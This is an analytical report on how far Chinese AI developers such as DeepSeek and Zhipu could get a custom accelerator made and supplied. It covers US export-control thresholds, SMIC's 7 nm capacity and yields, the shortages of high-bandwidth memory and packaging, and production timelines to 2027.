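A Chinese AI developer with a finished chip design still needs a foundry to make it. TSMC and Samsung have the best processes, but US law now almost entirely prevents them from making a competitive accelerator for a Chinese AI developer. That leaves SMIC, which makes advanced chips slowly, has to discard many of them, and has bigger customers to serve first.

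### The speed limits on foreign-made chips

US law applies to factories in Taiwan and South Korea because they use American equipment and software. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security kept this authority over foreign-made AI chips worldwide when it rewrote its rules in November 2026.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on its speed, which the rules express as total processing performance (TPP):

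TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operand

The second measure is performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The table's thresholds apply to data-centre chips and come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

| TPP | Licence needed for China if performance density is |
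|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Never |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Always |

A 600 mm² chip, a normal size for a large accelerator, reaches a density of 3.2 at a TPP of 1,920, so it has to stay below 240 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a TPP of 15,832, about eight times that limit. Using more silicon helps only a little, since even two dies (separate pieces of silicon) totalling 1,500 mm² would have to stay under a TPP of 2,400.

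A chip that slow could still be useful for inference, which often depends more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic. Nvidia designed its H20 this way, with a TPP just under 2,400 and plenty of fast memory, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. But in April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. A developer that copied the idea would risk the same licence requirement.

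### The presumption against advanced chips

A foundry can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be. In 2024 investigators found that processors TSMC had made to orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo, had ended up in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The bureau responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the customer tells them.

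The 2025 rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption. A designer that the US government trusted could vouch for the chip's speed. Otherwise, the foundry could package the chip itself, outside China, and certify that it contained fewer than 30 billion transistors, or an approved packaging company could package the chip and certify the count. The limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Companies headquartered in China can never join the list of trusted designers, so DeepSeek would have had to rely on the transistor count.

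Foundries may estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the highest density the process allows. The densities below are commonly cited estimates for TSMC's processes.

| Process | Transistors per mm² | Count for a 600 mm² chip | Largest chip under 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 million | 17 billion | Over 850 mm², the most a factory can print in one piece |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 55 billion | 330 mm² |
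| 5 nm | 138 million | 83 billion | 217 mm² |

Until November 2026, DeepSeek could in principle have ordered a 7 nm chip of up to about 330 mm² from TSMC, as long as it stayed just under 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closed that gap. It removed both routes based on transistor counts for designers located in China or owned by a Chinese parent, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It also added a licence requirement for restricted chips, whatever their destination, if the US government has neither approved nor authorised the designer. A small, slow DeepSeek chip would now face the same presumption as a fast one, even if DeepSeek could prove that it was slow.

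Setting up a company in Singapore to place the order wouldn't work either, because the rule depends on the buyer's ultimate parent company. The Korean newspaper ETNews reports that the change was meant to block such shell companies, and that Korean chip firms fear Samsung's foundry will lose some business because of it.

DeepSeek could still apply for a licence, but its chances are poor. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case only for chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026 and that ship to China from there. They review all other applications under a presumption of denial. A custom chip made in Taiwan fails both conditions, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licensed Nvidia H200 than of having TSMC make a custom chip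 with an eighth of the H200's computing power.

DeepSeek, at least, can still use older processes, since the presumption doesn't cover, for instance, a conventional 28 nm chip. But Google's first TPU, which TSMC made at 28 nm, performed only 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and it would be hard to serve a large language model cheaply with a modern chip made on that process. Zhipu probably can't use even these older processes, since few foreign foundries would want a customer on the Entity List.

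The November rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the bureau may still change it. Even if the bureau relaxed it, a newcomer would have to find room at factories that are already full. Axios reports that TSMC's executives have repeatedly said demand exceeds what they can make. The chance that a foreign foundry makes a competitive accelerator by December 2027 is perhaps 3 percent for DeepSeek and close to zero for Zhipu.

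### Keeping the chips outside China

Chinese companies have often used data centres in Malaysia or Singapore to rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. A developer might hope to use chips of its own design in a similar way, by having TSMC make them and a foreign data centre run them.

The November rule blocks this too. Exporters now need a licence to supply restricted chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100s would exceed the limit. If a custom chip had a TPP of 4,800, the lowest figure that always needs a licence, the limit would be 2,500 chips, a quarter of the number counted here as volume delivery. Officials will consider applications case by case, which Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes to mean they are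 open to granting some.

But a DeepSeek chip would probably need a licence well before that point, because the bureau's rule on direct and indirect purchases by Chinese companies applies wherever the chips are installed. Holland & Knight point out that the bureau claims the rule has always applied this way. That claim is open to challenge, but few suppliers would want to test it.

Banks have already reacted by reassessing a $1.2 billion loan for what would be ByteDance's largest data centre outside China, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese news site udn.

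### What ByteDance is buying from Qualcomm and MediaTek

ByteDance offers tentative evidence that the foreign route is still open. In June 2026, four people told Reuters that Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, was in talks to design custom chips for the company. Constantin (2026), in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, adds that the two sides had signed nothing, and that one source described the product as a video processing unit, with mass production planned by the end of the year.

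Days later Chen reported that ByteDance was also working with Qualcomm on its next CPU, partly to secure foundry capacity. ByteDance hoped to finish the design by early 2027 and mass-produce it in the second half of that year. In October, TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was in advanced talks with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. The deal was not final and its volume was undisclosed, but it could make ByteDance the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom-chip business, after Google.

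Qualcomm and MediaTek were on the first list of approved designers in 2025. If either certifies that a chip is below the speed limits, the foundry can accept that certification. This makes them valuable partners for a Chinese company, especially since November. But supplying ByteDance with a chip that exceeds the limits still requires a licence, whoever designed it.

Video processors and CPUs fit comfortably within the limits because they do little of the arithmetic that TPP measures. The MediaTek deal is harder to interpret because the chips may be slow accelerators, fast accelerators, or chips that do some other job in the data centre. If they are fast accelerators, the companies would need permission that officials would normally refuse. It is also unclear whether a foundry would treat MediaTek or ByteDance as the designer of a chip made to ByteDance's specification.

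The reports are good evidence that a Chinese company can still buy foreign-made supporting chips, but not that it can buy a competitive accelerator. They also predate the November rule. DeepSeek could try to hire an approved designer for a slow chip with fast memory, but its order would be much smaller than ByteDance's. An American partner would also have to explain the arrangement to the US government, which has just ordered DeepSeek's products off its systems.

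### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips

A DeepSeek accelerator would therefore almost certainly have to come from a factory in mainland China. SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips since at least 2023, when the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found one inside.

SMIC does this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints fine patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to sell one to China. SMIC instead uses the previous generation of machines, which shine 193-nanometre light through a film of water. These can print lines no closer than about 76 nanometres apart in one exposure, but the densest wiring on a 7 nm chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart.

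Engineers close the gap with multiple patterning. They can split a layer into two or more sparser patterns and print them one after another, each slightly offset from the last. They can also print widely spaced lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and dissolve the original lines. The film left behind forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process produces four times the original number of lines.

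ASML once estimated that the most demanding layers of a 7 nm chip take 34 lithography steps with the older machines but only 9 with EUV. Each extra pass also needs etching, cleaning and measurement, and adds another chance that dust or a misalignment of a few nanometres will ruin the chip. The older method can still give good yields, as it did in TSMC's first 7 nm process in 2018.

SMIC's 7 nm process is the sensible choice for a first accelerator, because 5 nm is harder to manufacture. In December 2025 TechInsights found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was made on a newer SMIC process, which packs transistors more tightly than SMIC's 7 nm process but less tightly than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. However, a phone processor covers little more than 100 mm², and a defect rate that is tolerable at that size can leave almost no working chips at 600 mm².

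In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm production, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's.

Huawei's yields have since improved. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40 percent of its latest Ascend processors worked, twice the share of a year before. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported a yield of only about 20 percent for Cambricon's main chips, which are made on the same SMIC process. The two figures may not count partly working chips in the same way, but Huawei has spent years tuning its designs to this process and has engineers who know it almost as well as SMIC's own. A newcomer's yield will probably start closer to Cambricon's than to Huawei's.

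### How many wafers a custom chip needs

A common formula estimates how many chips fit on a round wafer. It divides the wafer's area by the chip's area and subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a 600 mm² chip:

70,686 ÷ 600 − 942 ÷ √(2 × 600) ≈ 118 − 27 ≈ 90 chips

The number of wafers for an order then depends on the yield.

| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers for 10,000 chips | Wafers for 100,000 chips |
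|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 40% | 36 | 280 | 2,800 |
| 60% | 54 | 190 | 1,900 |

A developer could get more from each wafer by building its accelerator from two smaller dies. In the simplest model, in which defects fall at random, the yield is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

A 40 percent yield on 600 mm² dies implies about 0.15 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 63 percent of 300 mm² dies would work. A wafer holds about 197 of these smaller dies, so it would produce 124 good ones, enough for 62 two-die chips, compared with 36 of the large chips. Joining two dies requires a more complicated package and a fast link between them, which is hard for a first design. A simpler remedy is to include a few spare processing units and switch off the faulty ones, as most makers of large accelerators do.

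### How much SMIC can make

SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm capacity. In autumn 2025 its factories could together process about 450,000 wafers a month (in 300 mm equivalents), mostly on much older processes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the company was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity during 2026.

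Estimates of factory output are lower. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times had reported that Huawei planned to make 400,000. Kessler had an interest in showing that export controls were working, but even the number Huawei reportedly planned would need fewer than 50,000 wafers a month. The table shows how many wafers three large uses would need. It assumes 600 mm² AI dies with the yields reported for Huawei and Cambricon, and 107 mm² phone processors with a 60 percent yield.

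| Product | Number per year | Working chips per wafer | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend dies, 2026 plan reported by Bloomberg | Up to 1.6 million | 36 | 3,700 |
| Cambricon accelerators, 2026 plan reported by Bloomberg | 500,000 | 18 | 2,300 |
| Huawei phone processors | About 45 million | About 360 | 10,400 |

Together they need about 16,000 wafers a month. Orders from Alibaba, Hygon and others might bring the total to 25,000. Either SMIC had much less usable capacity than the think tank's figure, or its yields were worse than reported, or some of its lines were idle because customers had no memory to go with their processors.

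A reasonable range for 2027 is therefore 25,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, with the upper end assuming that SMIC reached 50,000 and then doubled it. This uncertainty matters little for smaller orders. Even at a 20 percent yield, a standard first batch of 25 wafers would give DeepSeek about 450 working chips and use at most a thousandth of a month's capacity. An order for 10,000 chips at the same yield would need about 2 percent of a month's capacity at the low end of the range. Only an order for 100,000 chips would be hard to fit in, at up to 22 percent of a month's capacity.

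### Who is ahead in the queue

If DeepSeek needs so few wafers, SMIC could presumably find room for it. The harder problem is persuading SMIC, and perhaps the government, that it should.

Foundries normally reserve capacity through long contracts, often with prepayment, and give the most help to customers who order the most. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the shortage was so severe that Chinese authorities were intervening in how SMIC's output was allocated, with priority for Huawei. SMIC doesn't publish the order in which it serves customers, so the order below is a judgement based on size and official favour.

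| Customer | Its claim on advanced capacity |
|---|---|
| Huawei | The largest customer, for both phones and AI, with government backing |
| Cambricon | A plan for 500,000 accelerators in 2026 |
| Alibaba | A chip unit that has already delivered 560,000 AI processors |
| Hygon | Server CPUs as well as accelerators, many for state customers |
| Baidu | Several generations of its own accelerator |
| Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren | Fresh money from recent stock-market listings |
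| DeepSeek | A large buyer of computing power, but with no finished chip |
| Zhipu | No chip, less money, and no design partner |

Some of these companies also use other foundries or have stocks of older chips, so they don't all compete for every wafer. But demand keeps growing. China's daily use of AI tokens reached about 500 trillion in June 2026, nearly four times the figure six months earlier, according to Global Times. ByteDance is adding to that demand. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of its model team, said on 5 December that the company would train larger models on Chinese chips, udn reported.

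An official who wanted to maximize Chinese computing power would have good reason to refuse DeepSeek a large order. At the yields above, a wafer gives 36 working Huawei processors but only 18 working chips of an untried design. Each custom chip would have to be twice as useful as a Huawei processor to make up the difference, and nobody can know whether it is until the first samples have been tested. The same official might readily approve 25 wafers for that test.

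DeepSeek has some bargaining power. It can afford advance payments, and its models are important enough to Chinese industry that SMIC or a ministry might make an exception. Its planned purchase of 160,000 Huawei accelerators gives Huawei a reason to keep DeepSeek happy, but also a reason not to help it become independent.

DeepSeek may move up the queue fastest through a partner. A design-service company or an established chip firm that already has a contract with SMIC could give DeepSeek's chip part of its allocation. This would also save DeepSeek the months it can take a new customer to agree terms and get access to a foundry's confidential design data.

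If DeepSeek completes a 7 nm design, it has perhaps an 85 percent chance of getting a trial run within two months of asking. Its chance of also securing enough wafers for 10,000 chips in 2027 is about 45 percent, because that depends on good samples and SMIC's priorities. Zhipu's chances are lower in both cases.

### Other Chinese factories

Chips could also come from factories other than SMIC's. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that companies linked to Huawei were building advanced factories in Shenzhen, and that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips could together make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. One was due to start production at the end of 2025 and the other two in 2026. Huawei disputed that it planned to launch its own factories.

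These plants could help DeepSeek indirectly. If Huawei moved some of its orders there, it would free capacity at SMIC, and the Financial Times expected smaller designers such as Cambricon, MetaX and Biren to benefit from SMIC's own expansion. A Huawei-linked plant is less likely to make DeepSeek's chip, because Huawei would in effect be making a rival to its own Ascend on lines that probably still have yield problems.

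Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is another candidate. Because it is new to advanced chips, it might welcome a famous first customer and give DeepSeek more attention than SMIC would. But DeepSeek would be testing a new design on an unproven process, and when chips failed, the engineers would have trouble telling which had caused the failure. That would make a one-year deadline harder to meet.

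### From tape-out to finished wafers

A wafer's time in the factory depends mainly on its number of patterned layers. Each layer takes roughly 1.2 days in normal production, or 0.9 days if the foundry lets the wafer jump the queue at every machine. The layer counts below are estimates for production without EUV, and the totals include four weeks for making the masks.

| Process | Layers | Urgent batch | Normal batch |
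|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 60 | 2.7 months | 3.3 months |
| 7 nm | 85 | 3.5 months | 4.3 months |
| 5 nm | 110 | 4.2 months | 5.3 months |

The foundry can save a week or two by starting on the transistors while the masks for the wiring are still being made. It can't do much else to hurry, because the layers have to go on one after another.

At 7 nm, an urgent trial run that taped out in mid-February 2027 would produce finished wafers around the end of May. Packaging takes another one to two months, so the chips would arrive in July, at the first deadline, with no time for testing. A developer using SMIC would therefore need to tape out by early January 2027 to have working samples by 7 July, or by early June to have them by 6 December.

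Volume production requires a second manufacturing run, after the one that makes the test chips. To have 10,000 chips serving users by 6 December 2027, a developer must allow about three and a half months for the wafers, one to two for packaging, and one to two for building and installing servers, so SMIC would have to start the wafers between mid-April and mid-June 2027. Unless DeepSeek tapes out within weeks of December 2026, it would have to order those wafers before it had tested any chips.

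Companies sometimes take that gamble. They can limit the risk by asking the foundry to build only the transistors, then hold the wafers until the first samples have been tested. If the samples have a fault in the wiring, engineers can correct the remaining masks and still use the wafers. If the fault is in the transistors, all 560 wafers are scrap. At perhaps $10,000 to $15,000 each, the wafers would cost DeepSeek $6 million to $8 million, which it could easily afford. Losing the slot would hurt more, because SMIC would have little reason to offer it another one soon.

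## Memory, packaging and substrates

Besides processors, a developer needs fast memory, packaging and substrates (the bases that connect packages to circuit boards). Fast memory is scarcer in China than factory capacity, and good substrates are running short worldwide.

### Why memory speed limits inference

When a model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens together, so it uses each number it fetches from memory many times. When the model generates the answer, the chip rereads the active weights (the stored numbers that the token needs) and the context in the KV cache for every token, and does little arithmetic with either. Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and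 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

For a single request, memory sets this ceiling:

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter + stored context)

DeepSeek's latest small model makes a good example. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it uses 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters to generate each token and stores 890 bytes of context per token. Suppose that each parameter takes half a byte, as the expert weights in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) do, that the conversation is 98,000 tokens long, and that the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, like that of Huawei's Ascend 950DT:

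4,000 GB ÷ (16 billion × 0.5 bytes + 98,000 × 890 bytes) ≈ 4,000 ÷ 8.09 ≈ 495 tokens per second

Faster arithmetic would not raise this limit. A real chip would fall short of it, because some weights take more than half a byte and no memory runs at full speed all the time. DeepSeek gets around the limit partly with a small helper network that predicts up to five tokens ahead, so the main model can check several predictions each time it reads its weights.

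The more important remedy is batching, where the chip reads the weights once for many requests. In a conventional model, batching 64 requests would produce almost 64 times as many tokens. DeepSeek's models gain less at first because different tokens need different experts. V4.1-Flash picks 6 of 384 experts in each layer for each token, so a batch of 64 tokens would need about 63 percent of the experts if the choices were random.

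The table applies this to four Ascend 950DT cards, since the model takes 276 gigabytes and one card holds 144. It excludes the time for arithmetic and for communication between cards.

| Requests at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 GB | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 64 | 182 GB | 5,600 | 88 |
| 256 | 293 GB | 14,000 | 55 |
| 1,024 | 365 GB | 45,000 | 44 |

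Serving DeepSeek's models cheaply therefore takes very large batches, and every request in a batch needs memory for its context. *TileLens* (2026) points out that memory size eventually limits the batch. After loading the weights, the four cards would have about 300 gigabytes left, enough for about 3,400 conversations of 98,000 tokens. They would have room for only 43 if each token took 70 kilobytes, as it did with V3. DeepSeek has thus solved much of its capacity problem in software, but it still needs the memory bandwidth.

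### High-bandwidth memory and the US controls

High-bandwidth memory is fast because it transfers data over many pins at once. Each stack has at least 1,024 data pins and contains up to 16 memory chips, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. According to Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack of the newest generation, HBM4, delivers as much data per second as 32 ordinary server memory modules.

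Suppliers have needed a US licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024. The control applies to memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff. Even HBM2E, which dates from 2019, delivers about twice that. Officials start from a presumption of denial if the buyer is headquartered in China, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. An exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* covers memory only up to 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which excludes HBM2E.

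Export controls on memory already attached to a processor depend on the processor's performance. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that smugglers exploit this rule by having Samsung and SK Hynix memory attached to nearly useless processors, then removing it in China. A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Stan also quotes TechRadar's objection that the story relies on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes. Still, the price suggests that a buyer with money can find some memory but that supply is far below demand. Smuggled parts would also be a legal risk for DeepSeek, which may soon have to describe its suppliers in a listing prospectus.

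### What Chinese companies can make

No Chinese manufacturer yet produces high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the most advanced.

| Generation | Introduced | Maximum bandwidth per stack | CXMT's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | Samples reported, with the packaging firm Tongfu |
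| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | Samples to Huawei |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | Samples to several chip designers; limited production due by the end of 2026 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | None reported |

CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E although only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* attributes these figures to Reuters' sources, who also said the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. That would be good enough for a first inference chip, since four stacks at HBM3 speed would give about 3.3 terabytes a second, four-fifths of the bandwidth in the example above.

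Volume is the harder problem. CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, and a packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, is to handle about 30,000 units a month. At full output, the plant could supply 7,500 four-stack accelerators a month for the whole country if a unit is a finished stack, or many times more if it is a wafer. CXMT's dates deserve some skepticism. It had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but was still limited to short trial runs in April, according to Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak*.

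Huawei announced two high-bandwidth memory designs of its own in September 2025, one with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second and one with 4, according to Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology*. It has shipped cards with the slower one but has never said who manufactures either. A faster design is on the draft programme of a chip conference in February 2027, but its manufacturer and yield are also unknown, as unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026) notes.

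Huawei stockpiled Samsung memory before the controls. Outsiders don't know how much is left, but China's stocks of foreign memory are shrinking, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 聯合新聞網's *華為攻HBM晶片叫陣韓廠 明年新一款高頻寬記憶體產品將亮相*. The clearest sign of shortage is that Huawei, according to Stan, has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find that memory themselves.

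### Who gets the memory first

Huawei has the strongest claim on Chinese memory production. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon come next, because both were already testing CXMT's HBM3E in August and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*. They can promise CXMT orders for hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek was talking to memory makers in July, but no report names it among the companies testing samples.

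Even established firms are struggling with the cost of memory. It led Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX to raise their prices in the summer of 2026, in some cases by half, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

If Huawei's customers have to supply their own memory, DeepSeek could also put any stacks it finds beside a proven Huawei processor. It would use them with its own chip only if it expected that to produce more tokens per stack, and it can't know that until it has tested samples of the chip.

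### Joining the processor to the memory

The wires between a processor and its memory are too fine for an ordinary circuit board. In the usual method, called 2.5D packaging, engineers place the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet, often made of silicon, that carries thousands of fine wires. They attach each part with tiny solder bumps, then mount the interposer on the substrate.

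TSMC dominates 2.5D packaging worldwide, but China has its own suppliers. SJ Semiconductor, a former SMIC joint venture, said in its listing prospectus that it earned about 85 percent of mainland China's 2.5D packaging revenue in 2024. JCET and Tongfu, two larger packaging companies, also offer the service. Chinese accelerator makers already ship hundreds of thousands of chips a year, many of them in such packages, so an order for 10,000 would need a production slot at existing factories rather than new ones.

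None of the three companies publishes its yield for these packages, but small differences in the success rate of each assembly step have a large effect on it. A package with one processor and four memory stacks has five parts to attach. If each attachment succeeds 98 percent of the time, 90 percent of the packages work. At 95 percent, only 77 percent do, and a developer would need almost 52,000 stacks to get 10,000 working accelerators. Each failed package could waste $16,000 worth of memory at grey-market prices. A newcomer's first batches will probably be nearer the lower yield, because a new combination of parts heats up and bends in ways that engineers have to learn by trial.

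Making the memory stacks is a separate packaging job, and China is weaker at it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warned in January 2026 that stacking and bonding could limit supply even if CXMT made good memory chips.

### The substrate shortage

The contacts on a chip are micrometres apart, while those on a circuit board can be millimetres apart. A substrate connects them through many layers of wiring, separated by an insulating film. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes at least 95 percent of that film, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* (2026). AI chips need larger substrates with more layers, so demand has grown faster than the number of chips.

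The substrate shortage reached Chinese AI chips by September 2026. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) describes Huawei, Hygon, ByteDance and the big packaging companies competing for capacity. ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. That is more than twice what Intel has committed in two recent supply agreements, so it may be more of a goal than a budget. Even so, a newcomer will be bidding against companies with plans on this scale.

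The substrate shortage is unlikely to ease soon. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a large Korean supplier, is building two new lines that will start in 2028 and 2030, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Substrate shortages emerge as AI chip market's new bottleneck*. Goldman Sachs expects the worldwide shortfall to grow from about 10 percent in late 2026 to 21 percent in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* relays an unconfirmed Chinese report that mainland customers would face an extra cut in packaging film supply.

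But a small order needs very little film. If a substrate is 80 millimetres square and has 16 layers of film, 10,000 of them use about 1,000 square metres. The Chinese company Huazheng, whose substitute film has reportedly passed tests in Huawei's systems, can make 3 million square metres a year. Getting time on a substrate maker's production line is the harder part. Each substrate is designed for one package, so a developer should order it before tape-out and allow perhaps four to six months.

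### Designs that avoid scarce memory

The simplest alternative is LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. CXMT makes it in large quantities, and it doesn't need an interposer. Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, an inference chip that Amazon has rented out since 2023, uses LPDDR, and so does the Axera AX8860P, a much smaller Chinese chip. But LPDDR is slower. With CXMT's fastest LPDDR and a 512-bit connection, a chip would get 683 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which limits a single V4.1-Flash request to about 84 tokens a second. LPDDR also uses more than twice as much power for the same bandwidth, by Ma and Patterson's estimates.

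GDDR, the memory used on graphics cards, is faster. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 gets 1.8 terabytes a second from it, nearly half the bandwidth of the 950DT, but has only 96 gigabytes of memory. The US control on high-bandwidth memory does not cover GDDR, but CXMT doesn't list GDDR among its products, so a Chinese developer would still depend on foreign suppliers.

Some designers put the memory on the processor. Reading a number there takes roughly a hundredth of the energy of fetching it from outside, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Cerebras, an American company, sells a chip the size of a whole wafer with 44 gigabytes of such memory. This design limits capacity. V4.1-Flash would fill seven of those wafers, or 1,200 of Groq's first chips, which hold only 230 megabytes each. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory. In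 China, this approach would avoid the memory shortage, but developers would have to order many more wafers from SMIC.

DeepSeek's best option may be to use separate chips for reading prompts and generating answers. Huawei already does this. Its 950PR, which reads prompts, has slower memory than the 950DT and costs about a third as much. A newcomer could make only the prompt-reading chip, with LPDDR, and leave generation to Huawei's cards. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading, so a 98,000-token prompt takes about 1.6 quadrillion operations, or four seconds on a chip that performs 400 trillion a second. Loading all the weights once over the 683-gigabyte-per-second connection takes only 0.4 seconds. Even if the chip processed the prompt in several pieces and reloaded the weights for each, slow memory would delay it far less than it would delay generation.

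The two kinds of chip also have to exchange the stored context. For V3, that context would have been about 7 gigabytes per prompt, which takes 137 milliseconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. For V4.1-Flash, it is 87 megabytes, which takes less than 2 milliseconds. DeepSeek would lose flexibility, because one kind of chip would stand idle whenever the balance between prompts and answers changed. It would also still depend on Huawei.

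### Could a newcomer get the parts?

The chances below are judgements. They assume the processors are ready and the parts arrive by September 2027, in time for the second deadline. The stack counts assume four stacks per chip and the packaging losses calculated above.

| Working chips | HBM stacks needed | Cost at $4,000 each | Chance with HBM | Chance with LPDDR or GDDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples | 440–520 | About $2 million | 90% | 95% |
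| 10,000 | 44,000–52,000 | $180–210 million | 35% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 440,000–520,000 | $1.8–2.1 billion | 5% | 20% |

Memory makers routinely give samples to potential customers, and a few hundred stacks are affordable even at grey-market prices. A developer ordering 10,000 chips would probably need CXMT to expand as planned and sell it some of the output, which T-Head and Cambricon also want. An order for 100,000 chips would take more than a year of the Shanghai plant's full output, if that output is measured in stacks. If the chips use ordinary memory instead, substrates and packaging become the main limits.

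A developer can't switch from one kind of memory to the other later, because the memory interface is part of the processor's layout. DeepSeek would have to choose before layout begins, when it could not yet know whether CXMT would deliver.

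## Whether the finished chip would beat the chips these firms can buy

A chip that runs a model in the laboratory is still months away from serving users, and the chips on sale improve in the meantime. A DeepSeek or Zhipu chip would therefore have to beat the chips Huawei is selling when the work is finished, which may be a generation better than those it sold when the design began.

### From first samples to steady service

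Engineers first power up a few chips at low speed and check the voltages, the clocks and the connection to memory. They then run single calculations, compare the results with the simulator's, and move on to one layer of a model and then the whole model. After that they test many chips at different temperatures and voltages to find a speed that nearly all of them can sustain. A standard lifetime test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and extra money does little to shorten it.

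Getting a model to run on a new chip is much easier than getting it to run fast, because engineers have to tune every routine to the chip. The first speed measurements are therefore a poor guide to what the chip can eventually do. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the choice of inference software can change the speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek V4 ran badly on AMD's chips when it was released in April 2026, but AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times as fast within 26 days.

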